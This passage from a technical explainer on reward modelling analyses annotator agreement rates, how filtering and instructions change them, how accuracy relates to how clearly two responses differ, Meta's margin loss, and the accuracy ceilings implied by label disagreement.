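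Researchers can also define agreement more loosely when annotators give ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that two annotators' ratings on a five-point scale were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases. Two people picking ratings uniformly at random would be that close 52% of the time.

### Whose agreement with whom

Papers use "agreement" for several quantities that differ even when every annotator's preferences stay the same. The table below shows four of them for one comparison on which 70% of a large pool of annotators prefers response A.

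| What the analyst compares | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Two annotators | 58% |
| One annotator and the majority of three others | 61% |
| One annotator and the majority of the whole pool | 70% |
| One annotator and the majority of a group of three that includes them | 79% |

The last figure is highest because each person's vote helps decide the majority. On first answers in MT-Bench, with ties excluded, two annotators agreed 81% of the time, but an annotator agreed with the majority 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues define that majority using all the human votes on a question, which apparently include the annotator's own.

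GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 81% of the time. A judge can have the higher agreement rate without being better than a person, simply by always choosing the majority's answer. In the 70–30 example, such a judge would agree with 70% of annotators, while the annotators would agree with one another only 58% of the time. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point with their A, A, B example.

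If a share *p* of annotators and a share *q* of researchers prefer the first response, a randomly chosen annotator and researcher will agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9, that is 66%, higher than the annotators' agreement with one another. It would be lower if most researchers preferred the second response.

Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time on the same type of comparison. The gap is small relative to the uncertainty. It is also not surprising that annotators had the higher rate, because OpenAI had trained them on the researchers' choices and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough.

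Later papers that compared their results with these figures did not always compare the same groups of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. It compares this with the 73% agreement among researchers in the 2020 summarization paper, although that paper also reported agreement among annotators, which was 72% in its training data.

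Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, people hired through online job platforms, about 63% of the time. They call this poor compared with the rates in OpenAI's two papers. The closest comparison is the 77% agreement between researchers and annotators in the summarization work, because the InstructGPT rate covers agreement among annotators only. Anthropic's check covered about 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it. The 63% figure does not measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

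People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A person with an 80% chance of choosing a particular response each time would repeat their choice equally often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and a participant who switched to "about the same" the second time apparently counted as inconsistent. Still, some of the disagreement between two annotators probably comes from choices that neither would reliably repeat.

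### Reported rates

MultiPref, one of the collections Jha used, has 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a weighted kappa across all four judgments. They also calculated one for HelpSteer2. Its annotators had rated each response separately, so the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two ratings as a preference.

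Several other data sets report agreement differently. For *RMB* (2024), a reward-model benchmark, students judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *HREF* (2024) gives a leave-one-out rate, which compares each annotator with the others who judged the same pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa for more than 40,000 comparisons in NVIDIA's later collection. For *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a method for making models safer, three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs.

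| Data | Whose choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | Annotators with one another | 72% in training data; 73 ± 2% in evaluations |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Annotators with researchers | 77 ± 2% on one subset |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73 ± 4% on the same subset |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Annotators who labelled the training data, with one another | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
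| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of annotators, with one another | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| MT-Bench, first answers, 2023 (Zheng and colleagues) | Annotators with one another | 63% with ties; 81% without |
| RMB, 2024 (*RMB*) | Annotators with one another | 70% for helpfulness; 86% for harmlessness |
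| HREF, 2024 (*HREF*) | Each annotator with the others | 67.0% |
| MultiPref (Jha) | Two experts | 49.9%, with ties |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Experts and crowdworkers together | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Three to five annotators, all judgments kept | Weighted κ 0.389 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) | The three annotators who agreed most, after filtering | Weighted κ 0.890 |
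| SHARD, helpfulness, 2026 (*SHARD*) | Three crowdworkers | κ 0.48, with ties |
| Personal ChatGPT queries, 2026 (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | The same person three days later | 68.0% |

Most of the raw agreement rates lie between 63% and 77%. For balanced two-way choices, this corresponds to a kappa between 0.26 and 0.54. MT-Bench's 81% is higher partly because the analysis dropped a third of the votes, and partly because its models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many pairs differed obviously in quality.

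The weighted kappas vary far more, from 0.268 for MultiPref to 0.890 for NVIDIA's later annotators. These two figures come from very different procedures, so they don't show that NVIDIA's annotators were three times as consistent.

### How selection and instructions change agreement

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each comparison. NVIDIA then kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded any comparison on which those three differed by more than two points. This filtering alone can produce high agreement. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would make the same choice, so keeping the three that agreed most would give an agreement rate of 100%. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's scale, which has more than two options, but it remains. Wang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that filtering contributed to their kappa, along with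 strict recruitment and quality control.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest judgments. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples that still had large disagreements raised it to 0.791. In all, NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about half of the annotations. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 is based on the unfiltered data and on differences between two ratings, which combine the noise in both.

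Filtering may well produce better training labels, but a developer who wants to know how often a new annotator would agree with the existing labels should calculate the agreement rate from judgments collected before any filtering. The rate after filtering can be reported next to it.

Choosing annotators more carefully does not always raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues screened the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to different groups' preferences. The separate group in the table took no screening test but agreed more often (77.3%, compared with 72.6% for the screened group). The test may have selected people with more varied views, or the two groups may have judged different comparisons. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to judge well too, and did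 not filter them by agreement. OpenAI dismissed its lowest-performing annotators during the summarization project, but Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labels of workers with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

Two groups of annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons, and the groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These comparisons were probably easier than average. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how Jha settled disagreements within each group, since two annotators who disagree have no majority. A developer who replaces crowdworkers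 with experts should measure agreement again, both within the new group and between the new group and the old.

Instructions can also make a large difference to agreement. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) refined the instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench*, which tests models on prompts that combine text and images, through several pilot rounds. Three annotators judged whether each response was correct and which of two responses was better. In the pilots, some objected to details that could not be determined from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Under the new instructions, annotators were to focus on major errors and count a major omission as a failing even when everything in the response was true.

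After the changes, the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75. On yes-or-no judgments of correctness, the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The second result can be converted into an ordinary agreement rate. When three people answer a yes-or-no question and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three possible pairs agrees. If the share of unanimous answers is *u*, the agreement rate is

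$$u + \frac{1-u}{3}.$$

Agreement between two annotators therefore rose from 74% to about 83%. The same formula gives an agreement rate of about 89% for the counselling benchmark, where all three practitioners agreed on 84% of pairs.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement by removing misunderstandings, as they seem to have done with the garage floor. They can also raise it by settling a question that annotators would otherwise have answered for themselves. If a guideline told everyone to choose the shorter response, agreement would be almost perfect, but the labels would no longer show what people like. When a developer changes the guidelines, it helps to have annotators judge the same sample of comparisons under both versions and to read those where the majority's choice changed.

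## Why accuracy and agreement are higher when two responses clearly differ

How often annotators agree also depends on the responses they compare. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two pairs from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, each with 22 votes. In one pair, both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the United States or see new ones, and the votes split 11–11. In the other, both summaries concern a relationship with a married man who still lives with his wife, but one contains a muddled sentence about friends, and all 22 votes went to the clearer summary. A reward model can learn to choose the clearer summary, but whether its choice on the road-trip pair counts as correct depends on which annotator supplied the label.

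### Meta's accuracy by strength rating

Touvron and colleagues grouped Meta's test comparisons by strength rating and measured the accuracy of both reward models on each group.

| Test set | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
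| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Accuracy falls at every step from left to right, even in the two rows where Meta tested a reward model on the other model's speciality. On "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, neither model did much better than chance. The overall averages don't show this variation, and they depend on how many pairs of each kind the test set contains. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators gave fewer strong ratings and many more "negligibly better / unsure" ones, because choosing between two good responses is hard.

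The drop in accuracy is steepest for the safety model on the safety test, where some pairs differ starkly because only one response is safe. The model was right on 94.3% of the pairs in which annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, but on only 56.9% of pairs with two safe responses and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. The 94.3% is a little too high, because Meta left out the pairs in which annotators preferred the unsafe response, and the model would probably have failed on most of them.

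Touvron and colleagues also state that annotators agree more often on distinct pairs, but they give no agreement rate for any strength rating in the main text or the appendix on fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Meta's evaluation of the finished chat models, in which three annotators compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance as kappa does, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models had written the responses. It was lower when the models won about equally often, as Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT did, and higher when one was clearly better, as Llama 2-Chat 34B was against Falcon 40B. This supports Meta's statement, although the pairs came from a different data set and Meta calculated the win rates and the agreement figures from the same ratings.

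### What the Bradley-Terry model predicts

Under the Bradley-Terry model, accuracy and agreement should rise together because both depend on the difference between the two responses' true scores. These scores describe annotators' preferences, and a reward model can only estimate them. If the better response's true score is higher by Δ, a share σ(Δ) of annotators prefers it. The last column of the table shows expected agreement, calculated from the earlier formula *p*² + (1 − *p*)² with *p* = σ(Δ).

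| Score difference Δ | Annotators who prefer the better response | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91.0% |

The middle column is also the accuracy of a perfect reward model, which always scores the better response higher. It is counted as correct whenever the annotator who supplied the label agreed with the majority.

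Agreement rises above chance more slowly than accuracy does. If the share of annotators who prefer the better response is 0.5 + *d*, agreement is 0.5 + 2*d*². At a score difference of 0.2, *d* is 0.05, so a perfect reward model's accuracy is 5 percentage points above chance, while agreement between two annotators is only half a point above.

### Varying labels and the reward model's own mistakes

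A real reward model also makes mistakes. Let *p* be the share of annotators who prefer the better response, and *q* the chance that the reward model scores that response higher. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to which annotator supplied the label,

$$\text{accuracy} = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2q-1)(2p-1)}{2}.$$

Accuracy falls when two responses are close in quality, for two reasons. Annotators split, so *p* approaches one half. A small error in the reward model's scores is also enough to reverse the order of the responses, so *q* usually approaches one half too.

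Suppose a reward model's estimate of each score difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. When the true difference is 3, the model picks the better response 99.9% of the time and reaches 95.1% accuracy, almost the same as a perfect model. When the difference is 1, it picks the better response 84% of the time, and its accuracy is 65.8%, compared with 73.1% for a perfect model. When the difference is 0.2, it picks the better response only 58% of the time, and its accuracy is 50.8%, compared with 55.0% for a perfect model.

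Accuracy alone cannot show whether a low score comes from annotator disagreement or from the reward model's errors. Meta's helpfulness model scored 54.7% on the least distinct helpfulness pairs. A perfect reward model would get that score if 54.7% of annotators preferred the better response in each pair. A poor model that picked the better response only 60% of the time would get the same score if 73.5% of annotators preferred it. Further training could raise the poor model's accuracy by almost 19 points, but could not raise the perfect model's. A second judgment on each pair would distinguish the two cases, since annotators would agree 50.4% of the time in the first and 61.0% in the second. Meta did not report these agreement rates, so it is unknown how much of the low accuracy on similar pairs came from the reward model's errors.

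Some of the errors on distinct pairs certainly came from the models. On the "significantly better" helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%. Meta scored both against the same labels, so the labels can't explain the 16-point gap.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Language models then compared each pair in both orders. With the standard instructions, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. A judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped is making a mistake, and finding that mistake requires no human labels. A reward model that scores each response separately can't make this mistake, but a generative one that reads both responses together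 can.

### When the same person supplies the rating and the choice

Each strength rating in Meta's table comes from the same annotator whose choice the reward model has to predict. An annotator who selects "significantly better" is less likely to be wavering than one who selects "unsure", so the labels in the "significantly better" column would be more predictable even if the responses there differed no more than those in the other columns.

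A model of how annotators give ratings shows how large this effect could be. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat a preference rating as one of several ordered levels, separated by thresholds ζ. The chance that an annotator gives a rating at or below level *k* is

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta).$$

This is equivalent to an annotator who perceives the score difference with random error. The annotator prefers response A if the perceived difference is positive, and gives a stronger rating for each threshold that difference passes.

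A perfect reward model could be more accurate on stronger preferences even if every pair in the test set had the same true score difference. If that difference were 1, annotators might call a preference weak when the difference they perceive is below 1 in size, moderate when it is between 1 and 3, and strong when it is above 3. The model would then score 61% on the weak preferences, 79% on the moderate ones and 87% on the strong ones, which would look much like Meta's results.

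If two annotators have judged each pair, a developer can avoid this problem by sorting the pairs by one annotator's rating and scoring the reward model against the other's choice. In the imaginary test set, accuracy would then be 73% in all three groups. If accuracy still rose with the rating in real data, the responses themselves would have to explain part of the rise.

Strength ratings probably depend partly on the responses themselves, because a reward model can partly predict them from the text alone. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, which use seven levels from −3 to +3. On 448 test comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Guessing levels uniformly at random would come within one level 39% of the time. However, NVIDIA had filtered its judgments for agreement,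 and ratings from single annotators, such as Meta's, are probably harder to predict.

### Measuring the difference in other ways

Several experiments group pairs by something other than the rating of the person who chose the winner. In OpenAI's summarization project, agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% to 80% depending on where the summaries came from. As Gooding and Mansoor recount, agreement was lowest for the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same RLHF-trained policy. It was highest for comparisons between a summary from an earlier model and one written by a person. If every pair in a group had the same score difference, those rates would correspond to differences of about 1.2 and 2.1. This is good evidence for Meta's claim about agreement, because the pairs were grouped by source rather than by anyone's rating. The hardest comparisons are also the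 kind a reward model has to make during RLHF.

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues used the gap between two models' win rates to measure how much the models differed. With ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and human judges rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the models furthest apart. Because GPT-4 was predicting people's choices, this is closer to a measure of accuracy than of agreement between annotators. A model's win rate averages many people's votes on many questions, so one annotator's strong feelings have little effect on it. But the gap describes the models rather than a particular pair of responses, and even a much weaker model sometimes writes the better answer.

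The builder of a test set can also fix the difference in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) pairs responses written to preset levels of quality, such as excellent and good, and annotators tended to prefer the higher level even when the two levels were adjacent. In the benchmark's analysis, about 66% of the preference above chance for the higher level is associated with length, assuming that being longer helps an excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it. A pair can therefore be easy to judge because its responses differ in length, and a reward model that favours long answers will do well on it.

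Another option is to ask many people. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They ranked the pairs by how many annotators considered the two responses similar in quality, then compared reward models' score differences with the average human preference. The correlation was lower among the more similar pairs than in the full set. They found the same drop when they selected pairs by disagreement, which they defined as

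$$1 - \frac{\text{votes for the more popular response} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all votes}}.$$

A pair with 12 votes for one response, 8 for the other and 5 ties would score 0.42. Language models that Jiang and colleagues used as judges also did worse on both kinds of pair.

A drop in correlation is weaker evidence than a drop in accuracy, because removing the most distinct pairs lowers the correlation even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. Suppose the reward model's score differences equal the human ones plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.89. If keeping only similar pairs reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest that developers train reward models mostly on clearly different responses, and their results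 are compatible with both explanations.

Ties are another sign of how hard a pair is to judge. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The analysis excluded one person, who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two of them both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68, or about 84% agreement if each answer won equally often. Meta's annotators couldn't call a tie, so some of the choices they marked "negligibly better / unsure" were probably close to random.

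In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first rated one "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first rated one "slightly better". Because the same person judged both times, a lasting personal taste could produce both a strong first rating and the same choice three days later, but a passing mood in the first session could not.

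The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference. The gap is 15 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +37, and that interval treats the 75 judgments as independent although only ten people made them. Part of the gap may also come from counting a switch to "about the same" as inconsistent, since that is a smaller change from "slightly better" than from "much better". The researchers still thought the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs. Its accuracy of 72.8% would probably be lower on the full set.

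### A result that points the other way

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, expected reward models to do worse when the two responses paraphrased each other. They had three annotators sort 150 pairs of responses, 25 from each of six data sets, as distinguishable or indistinguishable. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers compared the average estimate with the predictions of a popular public reward model from the Open Assistant project.

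The correlation was 0.640 on the 124 distinguishable pairs and 0.631 on the 26 indistinguishable ones. The abstract lists indistinguishable responses among the cases where reward models correlate weakly with preferences, but these two correlations are nearly equal. The average error, the gap between the predicted and estimated shares, was smaller on the indistinguishable pairs (0.176, compared with 0.244). The correlation varied more with the type of question, from 0.802 when a prompt had one correct answer to 0.572 when it had several.

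With 26 pairs, the true correlation on paraphrases could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.8, so the experiment cannot rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The smaller error is compatible with low accuracy, because a reward model can correctly rate two responses as about equally good and still score poorly on accuracy. If people split evenly between two paraphrases and the reward model predicts a 55–45 split, its error is 0.05, but it will match a single annotator's choice only half the time.

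Padmakumar and colleagues also meant something different by "similar". Their indistinguishable responses had nearly the same content, whereas Jiang and colleagues studied responses of similar quality that might have little in common. People may have no preference between two paraphrases, but they may split about evenly, each with a firm favourite, between a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a weaver. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a score difference near zero, because it uses only the share of people who prefer each response.

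### Training with a margin

Strength ratings can also guide training. In Meta's version of the ranking loss, the margin *m* is larger for stronger ratings:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

If the preferred response scores 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 2.31 with a margin of 3. With that margin, the score difference would have to reach 3.8 to bring the loss back to 0.37. The margin also raises the pair's weight in the training update from 0.31 to 0.90, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly can still have a large effect if an annotator strongly preferred one response.

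Touvron and colleagues compared training with two sets of margins to training without a margin. The small margins were 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order. Accuracy on the helpfulness test set was as follows.

| Strength rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
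|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The small margin raised accuracy in every row, by 1.3 points on the most distinct pairs and by about half a point on the others. Tripling the margin added another 0.1 to 0.3 points in the first three rows but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in the last, so the average fell slightly. These effects are small. Even if the test set held 14,000 comparisons, 1,000 from each of Meta's 14 batches, an overall accuracy near 63% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are more reliable than this error suggests, because all three were tested on the same pairs, but Meta reported no repeated training runs that would show how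 much accuracy varies from run to run.

The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, more so when it was large. Accuracy does not capture this shift, but Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to it. With a margin, σ of the score difference also no longer estimates the share of annotators who would prefer one response to the other.

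Other researchers have looked for better ways to set the margin. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates the strength of each preference instead of relying on annotators' ratings. When the researchers trained on only the strongest 10% of preferences, adding a margin helped only slightly because the responses already differed so much. Adding it across all the data helped more. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. During training, the model's current score difference on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one, so nobody has to decide whether "significantly better" should mean a margin of 1 or 3.

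Afsharrad and colleagues argue that Meta's margins are arbitrary and not based on any account of how annotators choose ratings. Their method learns the thresholds between ratings together with the scores. They compared the two methods on six combinations of three language models and two NVIDIA data sets. On RewardBench, the version of their method with symmetric thresholds beat the margin method in five combinations and tied in the sixth. On RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, it beat the margin method in four. Other ways of using the ratings sometimes beat both. The comparison did not include a model trained on the choices alone, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

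Lambert notes that most developers still discard the strength of a preference and train only on which response was chosen. Meta dropped its margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the data grew. This is likely because a large collection of choices already contains information about strength. If annotators nearly always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one but split evenly on two styles of greeting, training with the basic loss will produce a large score difference between the answers and a small one between the greetings.

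Meta had also changed which comparisons it used. Llama 3's annotators still rated their preferences on four levels, but the reward model trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Under Llama 2's large margins, these pairs would have had margins of 3 and 2, so the margin would have varied little. Dropping the similar pairs removes the noisiest labels, but it also removes training examples of close decisions. Meta restored some of these by having annotators edit preferred responses to improve them further, and training the reward model to rank the edited version above the original. An edit that corrects one sentence leaves two very similar responses, but the label is probably more reliable than a forced choice between them would be, because the annotator made the change on purpose.

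## What annotator agreement implies about the highest possible accuracy

Even a perfect reward model misses some labels when annotators disagree. On a comparison that splits annotators 70–30, it matches a randomly chosen annotator only 70% of the time. The accuracy ceiling of a test set is the highest expected accuracy any predictor could reach, given how much the labels vary between annotators. A reward model that scores 65% has little room to improve if the ceiling is 67%, but a lot if it is 85%.

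A low ceiling also makes good and mediocre reward models hard to tell apart, a problem that *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes for machine learning in general. Suppose every comparison splits 60–40. A perfect reward model would score 60% on average, and one that picks the more popular response only 80% of the time would score 56%. On 100 comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than the gap between the two models. A model can score slightly above 60% by chance on a test that small, but its chance of scoring over 80% is close to zero.

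### The range of possible ceilings

If a share *p* of annotators prefers the first response, a predictor that chooses it is right with probability *p*, and one that chooses the other is right with probability 1 − *p*. The best predictor takes the larger of the two. For a test set of *N* comparisons with one label each,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i).$$

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applies the same formula to emotion labels and expresses the result as the error that no classifier can avoid.

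Nobody knows the exact shares, but the agreement rate limits what they can be. Let *d* be the distance of *p* from one half, so that *d* is 0 for an even split and 0.5 for a unanimous choice. The ceiling for that comparison is 0.5 + *d*, and the expected agreement, as before, is 0.5 + 2*d*². Averaged over the test set,

$$C = 0.5 + \overline{d}, \qquad A = 0.5 + 2\,\overline{d^2}.$$

Because *d* is never more than 0.5, 2*d*² is never more than *d*, so *A* can't exceed *C*. This also follows without algebra, because a second annotator is one possible predictor of the first annotator's choice, and the best possible predictor must do at least as well.

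For the upper limit, the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the mean of *d* is at most √(2*A* − 1)/2. Together, the two limits are

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals the agreement rate if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest if all comparisons are equally contested. For example, an agreement rate of 63% could come from a test set where annotators are unanimous on 26% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 74%, which gives a ceiling of 63%. It could also come from one where every comparison splits 75.5–24.5, which gives a ceiling of 75.5%.

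| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 65.8% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 73% | 83.9% |
| 81% | 81% | 89.4% |

Real test sets probably lie between the extremes. If the share of annotators preferring the first response were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across comparisons, agreement would be 66.7% and the highest possible accuracy would be 75%. Other distributions with the same agreement would put the highest possible accuracy anywhere from 66.7% to 78.9%.

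Sampling error widens the range. The earlier example of 73% agreement on 500 comparisons had a confidence interval of 69% to 77%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 69% to 87%.

### The claimed ceiling of 60 to 70%

*RewardBench* (Lambert et al.) states that older test sets, such as Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and OpenAI's summaries, have accuracy ceilings between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. It cites *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, but that paper gives "about 0.6 to 0.7" as the rate of annotator agreement. It cites agreement rates of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers and 72.6% among the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data. *RewardBench* treats the agreement rate as an upper limit on accuracy, but the highest possible accuracy is at least as high as the agreement rate and can be higher.

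The two agreement rates are also a poor match for the test sets. The 72.6% rate comes from InstructGPT's comparisons, which are not among the older sets that RewardBench uses. For OpenAI's summaries, the relevant agreement rate is 72% to 73%, which puts the highest possible accuracy between roughly 72% and 84%.

Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which researchers agreed with crowdworkers, so it sets only a lower limit on the highest possible accuracy. Researchers' choices are one way to predict crowdworkers' labels, and the best possible predictor must do at least as well. But if crowdworkers always agreed with one another, the highest possible accuracy would be 100%, even if researchers agreed with them on only 63% of comparisons.

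Most reward models scored roughly 60% to 70% on both test sets in early 2024, but 70% was not a limit. Meta's helpfulness reward model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. The RewardBench paper's appendix lists even higher scores. One small reward model scored 75.7% on 6,192 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and another scored 76.7% on 9,000 comparisons of summaries. The standard errors are about half a point, so luck can't explain either result.

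The argument also works in reverse. If a reward model reaches accuracy *a* without leakage, the ceiling is at least *a*, and annotators must agree with one another at least

$$\frac{1+(2a-1)^2}{2}$$

of the time. The 75.7% score implies that Anthropic's crowdworkers would agree with one another on at least 63% of these helpfulness comparisons. For the summaries, the 76.7% score implies at least 64%, comfortably below the 72% to 73% that OpenAI measured.

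Two features of Anthropic's data may have raised the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on it. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, which probably removed many near-ties. The crowdworkers also wrote the conversations they judged, and at one stage roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Someone who asks terse questions may like terse answers, so the text can give clues to the judge's taste. The relevant share *p* is then the share among people who would have written that conversation, and they may agree with one another more than other people do.

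Estimates of label noise can suggest even lower ceilings. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flagged 38.97% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 47.77% of those in Stanford Human Preferences as possibly wrong. If no reward model could match the flagged labels, the highest possible accuracy would be 61% on Anthropic's data and 52% on Stanford's. But the best scores in the RewardBench paper are higher, at 75.7% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and 80.9% on a selected part of Stanford's.

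Pan and colleagues don't call their figures ceilings on accuracy, and there are good reasons not to treat them as such. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so a weak model will flag many correct labels. Their method also treats each response as a separate item, which means a decent response that lost to an excellent one may look mislabelled.

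A label can conflict with a good reward model's prediction without being a mistake. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and averaged their score differences. The average contradicted the label for about 25% of the training comparisons, which the paper treats as a sign of possible labelling errors. But if annotators split 75–25 on every comparison, a perfect reward model would also contradict a quarter of the labels, and each of those labels would be someone's real preference.

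Some of the labels that the reward models contradicted are probably errors. On the 500 validation comparisons where the reward models opposed the label most strongly, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 16.4% of the time. Where the average score difference was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with 54.4% of the labels, as expected for close comparisons.

### How a reward model can beat the agreement rate

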